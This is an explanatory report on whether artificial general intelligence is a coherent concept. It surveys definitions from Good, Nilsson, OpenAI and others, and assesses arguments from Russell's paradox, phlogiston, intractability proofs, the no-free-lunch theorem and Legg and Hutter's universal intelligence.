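# Whether artificial general intelligence is a coherent concept

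## What people mean by artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) with broad ability at or above the human level. It contrasts with narrow systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people reprogrammed much of it. The leading AI companies name AGI as their goal, but they define it differently, and some critics doubt that the usual definitions refer to anything. Most of the argument concerns what this report calls the *economic definition*, under which a system is AGI if it matches or outperforms people at most or all economically valuable work.

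The question is topical in late 2026 because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has come close to claiming that it has achieved AGI. When it launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September, its president, Greg Brockman, thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but he would not formally declare AGI and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). In December its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). Keeping that promise would settle whether OpenAI had achieved AGI under some definitions but not others.

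### From Good's machine to the OpenAI charter

The idea of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This sets the standard about as high as possible, since the machine must outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines. Strictly, his argument requires the machine to surpass people only at designing machines, so it would still hold if the machine were bad at poetry.

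The phrase "artificial general intelligence" spread from a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed the phrase. The editors had rejected "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for the claim that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, while discussing the future of warfare, but Goertzel didn't learn of this until some years after choosing his title.

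The name was partly polemical. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as games and who wanted the original goal back. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative aimed at everybody else. The enthusiasts also wanted more than good performance. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the definitions, cites Goertzel's own loose definition, which includes a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, as well as the ability to learn to solve problems that the system knew nothing about when it was built. Most later definitions leave out self-understanding.

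In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an *employment test* for human-level AI to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Nilsson's test, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces at length, requires AI programs to be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and it measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample, taken from a list of American job classifications, includes computer programmer, paralegal and financial examiner, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide, so software without a robot body would fail a good part of the test. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered that people do all of them, and that "human-level" could hardly mean anything less.

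In another passage from the same article, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson says that if researchers achieved human-level AI, machines could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a special-purpose machine for each job. The employment test alone does not distinguish between these approaches, because a collection of narrow machines, one for each job, would pass it without any of them being general.

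OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains the best-known version of the economic definition, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the charter that month. The definition is stricter than Nilsson's in that systems must do better than people, rather than just do acceptable work. But it is looser than a full pass on his test, because "most" allows systems to fail at up to half of the work. The charter also requires autonomy, which excludes software that only helps a lawyer work faster. Because it refers to "systems" in the plural, a collection of specialized systems might qualify, as it might under Nilsson's test.

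The charter's definition is not limited to work at a computer, although many people now read it that way. According to Mitchell, definitions of AGI stopped covering physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of *cognitive tasks*, which need no body, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes a further narrowing, to most of the economically valuable tasks that a person could do at a computer.

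OpenAI has not always used the same wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a description that does not mention work, while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps AGI in the company's mission but does not define it.

### Work, abilities and learning

Current definitions fall roughly into three families. One measures *performance at work*, and the charter's wording is its standard example. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a similar definition for what he calls "transformative AI". According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), an agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" if it performs a job without revealing that it is an AI and the employer ends up hiring it. Transformative AI has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This weighting improves on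 the charter, which doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, though each could give a different answer.

Work is an attractive yardstick because jobs already exist in great variety and nobody designed them to test machines. But Fletcher and Khan call companies' definitions of AGI political instruments, because the wording influences what outsiders measure and which difficulties a company can put off.

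Definitions by *a profile of mental abilities* start from psychology. Adams and colleagues aim for a system that could reach or exceed "human-level performance in the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities", and their road map follows human development from birth to adulthood. On this approach, one missing ability counts against a system however well it does elsewhere. Their example is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* and then missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. They judged that Watson, like Deep Blue, lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. But they thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of it. They therefore fell back on Nilsson's paid tasks as a pragmatic goal, using work as a proxy for abilities they could not measure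 directly.

The remaining family of definitions is based on *efficiency at learning new things*. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the designers built in, experience is the practice the system has had, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the new tasks lie from the practised ones. If two programs solve the same unfamiliar puzzle equally well, one after a million similar puzzles and the other after three, a definition based on performance rates them equally, while Chollet's rates the second far higher. In Fletcher and Khan's summary, he objects to measuring performance because developers can raise it with enough data or narrow optimisation while showing very little about whether the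 system generalises.

Chollet's formula gives a degree of intelligence, but AGI is supposed to be something that a system either is or is not. A threshold requires a benchmark, and the obvious candidate is the efficiency of a human learner. Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition that doesn't mention people. According to jasmi.news, Legg later also moved to a human benchmark for AGI because he considered people the most natural reference point.

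### How small words move the target

Fletcher and Khan compare three company wordings. Microsoft reports a common view of AGI as the point at which an AI can "match human performance at all tasks". Google DeepMind describes it as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's charter requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Neither the Microsoft wording nor the OpenAI wording implies the other. A machine exactly as good as people at everything satisfies Microsoft's but not OpenAI's, while a machine that beats people at three fifths of all work and is useless at the rest satisfies OpenAI's but not Microsoft's.

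A hypothetical system, Clerk, shows the effect of the other words. Clerk works without supervision, but only through a computer. It outperforms experienced workers at nine tenths of paid cognitive tasks, measured by wages, and does badly at the remaining tenth, which are long projects that require learning from mistakes along the way. Its developers have to retrain it for each new kind of task. Suppose also that cognitive tasks account for 60 percent of all wages.

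| Wording | Does Clerk qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Yes, narrowly: 0.9 × 60 = 54 percent of wages | "most"; physical work counts |
| Google DeepMind: at least as capable at most cognitive tasks | Yes, if unpaid tasks go the same way | "most" and "cognitive" |
| Microsoft: match human performance at all tasks | No | "all" |
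| Good: far surpass all intellectual activities of anyone | No | "all" and "however clever" |
| Nilsson: the fraction of jobs done acceptably | A score, with no pass mark short of every job | whole jobs, manual ones included |
| Adams and colleagues: the full breadth of abilities | No | cannot learn new tasks without its developers |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | A score, probably a poor one | the amount of retraining |

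Clerk meets the charter's definition, but it could stop meeting it without changing at all. If *a* is the share of cognitive work at which a system without a body outperforms people, and *c* is the share of all wages paid for cognitive work, the system qualifies only when *a* × *c* is greater than one half. With *a* at 0.9, Clerk stops qualifying once *c* falls below about 56 percent. If *c* is less than one half, no system without a body can qualify, even if it is perfect at every cognitive task. A reader who assumes the charter means only cognitive work avoids this problem but is using a different definition.

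The entry in Nilsson's row depends on how the tasks Clerk does badly are spread across jobs. If the tenth of the work that Clerk does badly is concentrated in a few occupations, Clerk can completely take over nearly all the other desk jobs. But if every desk job includes some of that work, Clerk can do most of each job but can't completely take over any of them.

Definitions also differ on whether a system must already be able to do a job or only be able to learn it. A second hypothetical system, Apprentice, starts out knowing little but can learn any desk job in three months, as a good graduate might. On its first day it would fail every test of present performance in the table. Nilsson would still have recognised it as the kind of machine he wanted, and it would score higher than Clerk on Chollet's measure. No human meets a strict "can do today" standard either, since nobody can do the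 work of a paralegal, a programmer and a geographer without training.

The company definitions also do not specify which people they mean by "humans". Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls an AI "human level" only if it does any task at least as well as an average person, and "superhuman" only if it exceeds the best person at all or almost all tasks.

### Capability and diffusion

All of these definitions concern *capability*, meaning what a system can do if given a task, whether or not anyone ever gives it one. *Diffusion*, the spread of a capability into actual use across firms and households, can lag far behind. jasmi.news cites electricity, which took decades to spread, and expects the outside world to look much the same the day after a company declares AGI.

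Cost is one reason for the lag. When OpenAI's o3 model took Chollet's ARC-AGI test, in which the system sees a few examples of a pattern of coloured squares and has to complete a new one, each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient setting and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to figures Chollet gave Science News. The model had the capability, but at those prices hardly anyone had a reason to use it routinely. The charter's definition doesn't mention price, so a system that did a $10 job better than a person, but for $1,000, would apparently count as outperforming the person. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by the Foresight Institute, describes a more demanding scenario in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on. Employers would have a strong motive to adopt such machines, though adoption would still take time.

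Full employment is therefore not evidence by itself that AGI does not exist, nor is heavy spending on AI evidence that it does. Inferring from economic statistics whether AGI exists also requires an estimate of how quickly the technology spreads.

### The supposition

Much of the dispute is about the hypothetical that some system does every economically valuable cognitive task better than any person. We call this *the supposition*, and it is a claim about capability. It is stricter than the charter's definition because the system must outperform every person at every such task, but looser because it leaves out physical work. Both differences make it similar to Good's machine.

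Some critics hold that nobody can reason about what would happen if artificial general intelligence existed, either because the idea contradicts itself or because that world would differ too much from ours for any conclusion about it to be trusted. Their opponents hold that the term describes a well-defined target, however distant, and that if a system reached it, economists could measure the effects on wages, output and employment.

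## The ways in which a concept can fail

The claim that AGI is incoherent can mean at least six different things. Some of them, if true, would make the probability of AGI zero, while others would only require forecasters to word their questions more carefully. Critics often allege one of the serious faults but give arguments for a milder one.

### Six faults and what they do to a forecast

A *contradictory* definition excludes every possible instance, so nobody needs to search for a round square to know that none exists. If the definition of AGI were contradictory, the probability of AGI would be zero at every date. Asking what would happen after AGI arrived would also be pointless, because anything follows from a contradiction. But the fault lies in the wording, and a small change may remove it, such as replacing "round square" with "square with rounded corners".

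*Vagueness* is much less serious. No exact number of grains makes a heap of sand, but three grains clearly aren't a heap and a lorryload clearly is. A forecaster can allow for vagueness by giving a range. Suppose AGI means AI systems that outperform people at most paid work, and the share of work at which they do so rises by five percentage points a year. Setting the threshold for "most" at 70 percent instead of 50 then delays the date of AGI by four years. That difference matters for a forecast about next year but hardly at all for one about the end of the century.

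"Tall" is also vague, but it has another fault, a *missing parameter*. A man of 1.80 metres is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player, so "Is he tall?" has no answer until someone supplies a comparison. "Human-level" has the same fault if nobody says which humans. Two forecasters who expect AGI in 2028 and 2045 may not disagree if one means the average person and the other means the best expert, and averaging their dates would not produce a forecast for either level.

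A consistent and fairly precise term may still *refer to nothing*. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and it took experiments to show that no such substance existed. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could still soundly predict that a dry log would burn, but any forecast of when someone would isolate phlogiston was worthless.

The concept of a perpetual motion machine fails through *practical impossibility*. Physicists know exactly what would count as one, so they can show that it would violate the conservation of energy. If AGI had this fault, its probability would be close to zero, or it might arrive very late if the obstacle were cost rather than physical law. A proof of impossibility needs a definition, so a critic can't consistently hold both that a definition has no determinate meaning and that mathematicians have proved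 that nothing can satisfy it.

Finally, some words *mix description with value judgement*. People who agree on everything a farmer did to his animals may still disagree about whether it was cruel. Similarly, two forecasters could agree on everything machines will be able to do in 2035 but disagree about whether those machines are AGI, and no measurement would settle it. They can still compare forecasts if they first agree on what to count.

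The concept of AGI would be incoherent in the strict sense, meaning that it could not apply to anything, only if it contained a contradiction or required a parameter that nobody can supply.

### Russell's paradox and self-reflection

The essay *Waiting for the Barber* tries to show, unusually directly, that the concept of AGI is contradictory. It argues that we define AGI as human intelligence, that human intelligence is boundless and self-referential, like a "set of all sets", and that AGI is therefore a paradox. On this view, asking when AGI will arrive is like asking for the value of one divided by zero.

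Bertrand Russell found a comparable problem in early set theory, which assumed that any description picks out a set. He considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* calls *R*. If *R* is a member of itself, it doesn't meet its condition for membership, so it is not a member. If *R* is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. Both answers lead to a contradiction, so there is no such set.

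Self-reference alone doesn't produce a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the set of all non-teacups, which is not a teacup and so belongs to itself without contradiction. Russell's contradiction also needs a negation, because *R* contains exactly those sets that do *not* belong to themselves. The barber of the essay's title has the same problem, since he must shave exactly those people who don't shave themselves. If he instead shaved whoever paid him, he could shave himself or not without contradiction.

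The essay's evidence for self-reference is that people think about how they solve problems, learn how to learn, and can reflect on their own reflection. None of this involves negation. A chess player who reviews her games and notices that she rushes her endgames is using one ability to examine another. Similarly, a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can translate its own source code. A contradiction would require something like a demand that a system correctly predict the behaviour of every agent, including one that reads the prediction and does the opposite. No system or person could meet that demand, so it can't be part of human-level intelligence.

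Boundlessness doesn't make a concept contradictory either. Nobody could list all the even numbers, but a simple rule determines whether any given number is even, and the essay uses them as an example of a perfectly good set. If human abilities were endless, nobody could test a machine on all of them. That would be a problem for measurement, and a forecaster might have to settle for testing a sample.

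The premise that AGI means human intelligence is also doubtful, since OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. The essay's own remedy is compatible with this economic definition. Set theorists escaped the paradox by allowing only "all *x* in the set *A* with property *P*", where *A* is an existing set, instead of "all *x* with property *P*". The essay proposes the same restriction for AI, with "knowledge work" as the set *A*, because the economy already supplies job descriptions, task lists and professional standards. But a system that outperformed people at everything in that set would satisfy the economic definition, at least for cognitive tasks. So even if the argument worked against "human-level intelligence", it would give no reason to call the economic definition a paradox.

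The essay is right that people who say "we achieved AGI" and people who deny it may be using the term differently. The term is ambiguous because it leaves a parameter unstated, and stating that parameter removes the ambiguity.

### What human performance proves

Human beings also provide a positive reason to think the economic definition is consistent, which we can call the *existence argument*. People, working together and using their tools, already do all of today's economically valuable work. A contradictory description is never true of anything, so the description "does all of today's economically valuable work" is not contradictory.

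The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrow because the abilities are spread across a population, not found in a single worker. Nobody is a surgeon, a patent lawyer and a deep-sea welder at once, and abilities that exist separately may be hard to combine. No one is both an Olympic gymnast and a champion sumo wrestler, for example. The argument leaves open whether one system could be good at everything, a question to which the no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning is relevant. The charter's use of the plural "systems" partly avoids this question.

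The argument shows only that some arrangement of matter can do the work, namely several billion human bodies and their equipment. It doesn't show that a machine could, so a different argument is needed for computer chips.

The word "outperform" causes a subtler difficulty. A person can match human performance but can't outperform everyone, since that would include herself. There is usually room to improve on the best human performance, but some tasks have a ceiling. If a cashier always gives the right change, a machine can't do so more often. If "better" meant only "with fewer errors", a system better than any person at *every* task would be impossible as soon as one valuable task had a flawless human performer. This is much closer to a real contradiction than the comparison with Russell's paradox, and it affects both Good's ultraintelligent machine and the supposition. Counting speed and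 cost as part of performance, or allowing ties, would remove it. The charter's wording avoids the problem if tasks with ceilings make up less than half of all work.

The existence argument also covers only the work people do now, not tasks that may become valuable later. A forecaster therefore can't put the probability of AGI at zero by logic alone, but the argument doesn't help them choose between 2 percent and 90 percent.

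### General intelligence and phlogiston

In October 2025 Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compared general intelligence to phlogiston. In a social media post, she called it "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real" and added that a richer scientific framework could better explain whatever the concept once explained. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog post that quotes her, takes her to mean that scientists now break intelligence down into many capabilities, which can be present in different combinations, so researchers should pursue the particular capabilities they want.

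This argument needs three premises to count against AGI. The first is that the term "general intelligence" was meant to explain why people can do so many things. The second is that science has replaced that explanation with a better one that does not include general intelligence. The third is that AGI means a machine that has general intelligence in this explanatory sense.

The claim about science has some support. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and some psychologists attribute this to a hidden common factor, Charles Spearman's *g*. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the criticism that the statistical method behind *g* can show that a common cause would fit the scores but can't rule out other causal structures that fit equally well. This criticism is weaker than the case against phlogiston, because chemists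 had positive evidence that phlogiston theory was wrong, such as the fact that metals gain weight when they burn. The critics of *g* have shown only that the test scores don't establish a single cause, so there may still be one.

The premise about meaning is even weaker. Chemists gave up phlogiston but kept talking about fire, because people can observe fire whatever its explanation. The phrase "does most paid work better than people" is more like "fire" than "phlogiston", because it describes results that a machine could produce with one general mechanism or a thousand special ones.

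The blog post makes a similar reply, using the word processor as an example. No science treats "processing words" as a natural category. Typewriters did part of it before computers existed, and people still earn a living by writing. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and it transformed offices that had employed many people, mostly women, to process words by hand. AGI could be a product in the same sense, a package that covers enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop paying people to do them. It wouldn't have to cover every task, just as the word processor didn't take over everything a secretary did in the 1960s.

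This is a good reply to the charge that AGI means nothing, but "enough" is vague, and the example is a little too convenient. People could settle what "word processor" meant by pointing at one, but nobody can yet point at an agreed example of AGI, so its meaning depends more on its definition. The reply also depends on an empirical claim, that many intellectual tasks "come bundled together". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a cautious reading of *g* as mere shorthand for the correlation between scores on different tests, with no hidden cause. Anyone who expects machines' abilities to come bundled needs there to be a correlation of this kind among them, even if they agree with Vallor about causes.

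Vallor's criticism does count against some forecasts. Someone might argue that a machine with general intelligence will be able to do scientific research, run companies and design its successors, because general intelligence is what those activities require. If general intelligence is not a single thing, this inference fails, and each ability needs its own evidence. The blog post accepts this consequence and warns against extrapolating general intelligence to any future machine. A forecast that machines will do most of today's office work doesn't need that inference.

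### Values in the definitions

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI depends on assumptions about what is valuable or which goals are worthwhile. They start from the claim that intelligence is what philosophers call a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, like health or well-being. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly a way of approving of it. Researchers who define or measure a thick concept have to decide which behaviour to count, and their values influence that decision.

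The paper supports this with cases:

- OpenAI's charter measures AGI by economically valuable work, which the authors take to assume that other work is less valuable.
- Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.
- The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should go into an average American home and make coffee. A framework by Morris and colleagues (2023) leaves out physical tasks altogether, without explaining why, although such tasks are apparently no harder to test.
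- Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. The models of the time were bad at arithmetic and at keeping to the facts, so these must have been among the less important parts.

Even definitions meant to be neutral involve such choices. Morris and colleagues want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best vocabulary for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risks, and the best one for assessing risks depends on which risks one thinks most important.

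Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say explicitly that they don't regard these value judgements as a flaw. They think people can legitimately disagree about them, and they want the disagreement to be open and to include people outside the companies that build AI. So anyone who cites the paper as proof that AGI is incoherent has misread it.

Their general claim is convincing, but the values involved in choosing a definition are separate from those involved in applying it. A government that sets a poverty line makes a political choice, and a statistician who opposes the government can still count the people below the line. Someone who thinks wages are a terrible measure of what work is worth can still determine whether machines outperform people at more than half of all work, measured by wages. Their reading of the charter also goes further than its words require. A company could define AGI by paid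 work because it wants to predict what will happen to jobs, or because wage statistics exist, without thinking that unpaid work matters less.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig refer to "the most important parts of AGI", which can't be measured until somebody decides what is important. Applying the description therefore requires a value judgement, and a forecast about it would partly be a forecast of people's opinions.

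### Proofs that nobody could build it

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer could handle large cases. The paper supports understanding human cognition as a form of computation, but objects to inferring from this theoretical possibility that anyone could feasibly build such a system. It concludes that whatever AI companies produce in the short run will be "at best decoys". The objection is therefore that AGI, like a perpetual-motion machine, can't be built in practice, not that the concept is meaningless or contradictory.

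The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a reasonably short program that behaves acceptably in new situations. The standard is deliberately low. Her program only has to do slightly better than random guessing, which succeeds 4 percent of the time if 4 of 100 possible behaviours are acceptable. The margin may even shrink as situations get larger, provided that for situations of size *n* it stays above 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed number *d*. If even this task is intractable, producing a full human equivalent by learning from data should be hopeless.

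The argument that Dr Ingenia's learning problem is intractable uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a sample of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to find out which. Under standard assumptions, no fast method solves this in general. But if Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on the labelled strings. If it returned a program that beat chance, a perfect program would exist, and if it didn't, none would. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so under the same assumptions she can't have such a method.

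This last step has a gap, which Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a reply since published in the same journal as the original paper. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on samples of human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from *any* source that a computer can efficiently imitate. Human behaviour is far more orderly than an arbitrary source of this kind. For instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the images people look at have a characteristic structure. A method might exploit this order to succeed with human behaviour but still fail with arbitrary strings. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

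Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would lead to false conclusions about other tasks. The mathematics does not depend on the samples being human behaviour, so one could replace "AGI" throughout with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but programs have learned to do it. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

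A defender of the proof might reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including the scrambling functions of cryptography, so human behaviour contains patterns that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy answers that such cases may be uninteresting. No machine can predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but nobody would call this a failure of intelligence. And when people carry out complicated algorithms, the code for them often already exists and could be in the training data. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" mathematically and then show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters. The imprecision that critics dislike in the idea of AGI therefore also makes it hard to prove AGI impossible.

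Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable, so the question of feasibility is still open. Even a repaired theorem would have limited consequences for the economic definition, because it would apply to learning from samples of human behaviour. A bookkeeping program has to produce correct accounts, not the accounts a person would have produced, and developers could also train it by checking its results.

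In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call AGI "mathematically impossible". Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, but they argue that mathematics can only partially model complex systems such as human beings and their surroundings, so no program can reproduce human intelligence. They describe these systems as *non-ergodic*, meaning that what happens over time along one path can differ from the average over all possible paths. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent a round, because 1.5 × 0.6 is only 0.9 over two rounds. Similarly, the future may follow a different pattern from the past data a system learned from, so good performance in training does not guarantee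 good performance later.

The existence argument suggests an objection to this. If brains are physical systems and computers can simulate any physical system, then a computer could do what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, reply that the second premise is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, and it confirms that the existence argument doesn't show how to build AGI.

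The economic definition doesn't require a copy of a brain, and non-ergodicity affects people too. A human lawyer also learns from past cases and then handles new ones in a changing world. She has no guarantee of success but still does useful work. To outperform her, a machine only has to cope with change better than she does. Landgrebe and Smith show that a learning system has no guarantee of success, which is much weaker than showing that it can't match people.

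*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses human origins to argue against claims of intractability. A physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If no physical process can do this tractably, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened here, or computer scientists' widely believed assumption that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check is false. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumption than accept the unlikely event. But the unlikely event is not so easy to dismiss, since only a planet where it happened would have anyone to discuss it. The process also took billions of years, so it could be tractable in the computer scientist's sense and still be far beyond any company's budget.

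## Whether any intelligence is general

A system could be general in two senses. It could be *universal*, meaning that it succeeds at every possible problem. Or it could be general in the ordinary sense, meaning that it succeeds across the wide range of problems found in a world like ours, as people do when they learn to cook, drive and keep accounts. No system can be universal, because no system can reliably predict fair coin tosses. Several well-known arguments against AGI prove little more than that universality is impossible, but they draw conclusions about generality in the ordinary sense.

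### No free lunch

Critics who think no intelligence can be general often cite *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), which proved that if a search algorithm does unusually well on one class of problems, its worse performance on the others cancels the advantage.

A small example shows why. Each of three boxes, *a*, *b* and *c*, either contains a prize ("yes") or is empty ("no"), so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens the boxes one at a time until she finds a prize.

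| Contents of *a*, *b*, *c* | Boxes opened in the order *a*, *b*, *c* | Boxes opened in the order *a*, *c*, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | no prize to find | no prize to find |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 3 |
| no, no, yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes, yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Every other order also gives a total of 11, or about 1.6 boxes per arrangement with a prize. Whichever box she opens first contains a prize in four of the eight arrangements. If it is empty, four arrangements remain, and whichever box she opens next contains a prize in two of them. Finding one box empty gives her no information about the others, so no strategy is better than any other.

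This result depends on counting all eight arrangements equally. Suppose instead that prizes cluster, so that the contents change at most once along the row. This excludes "no, yes, no" and "yes, no, yes". In the five remaining arrangements with a prize, the order *a*, *b*, *c* requires 8 boxes in total and the order *a*, *c*, *b* only 7, so checking both ends first is better. The two excluded arrangements would cancel this advantage, since their totals are 3 and 4, but they don't matter to a searcher who never meets them.

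The effect of equal weighting is more extreme in larger cases. A row of 100 boxes allows about 10³⁰ arrangements, and the contents change at most once along the row in only 200 of them. Nearly all the others look like coin tosses, with no pattern to learn. An equally weighted average over all the arrangements therefore mostly measures performance on noise, where no searcher does well.

The problems people face have a lot of structure. Dropped cups fall every time, and a language has nearly the same grammar this year as last year. The theorem rules out a universal problem solver, but paid work is a tiny and highly patterned part of the space of possible problems, so the theorem leaves open whether one system could be good at all of it.

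### A score over every computable environment

Equal weighting is not the only way to take every problem into account. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula that gives simple environments more weight than complex ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

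- π is the *agent*, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard would count.
- μ is an *environment*, a rule that determines how likely each observation and reward is, given what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
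- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their example environments is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if she is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, a player who notices the bias and changes her guess will do better, so the game rewards learning.

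Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and weighting environments by simplicity similarly rewards agents that expect simple patterns.

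Under this measure Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it plays only chess and the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. It scores lower than a crude program that only records which actions have led to rewards, since that program can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses.

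They also reply to critics who cite the no-free-lunch theorem, pointing out that it doesn't apply to a measure that weights environments unequally. They allow that some other theorem might limit how well any computable agent can score, but they know of none.

The best-known objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Formally, K depends on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and a card game. If their shortest programs on one machine were 3 and 5 bits long, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that was perfect at the maze but scored zero at cards would get 0.125 overall, and an agent with the opposite abilities would get about 0.031. On another machine, the card game might take 3 bits and the maze 5, which would reverse the ranking.

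This effect is limited, because changing machines can lengthen a program by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for one machine to simulate the other. But a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter propose using only simple reference machines, and expect the choice among them to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. They admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

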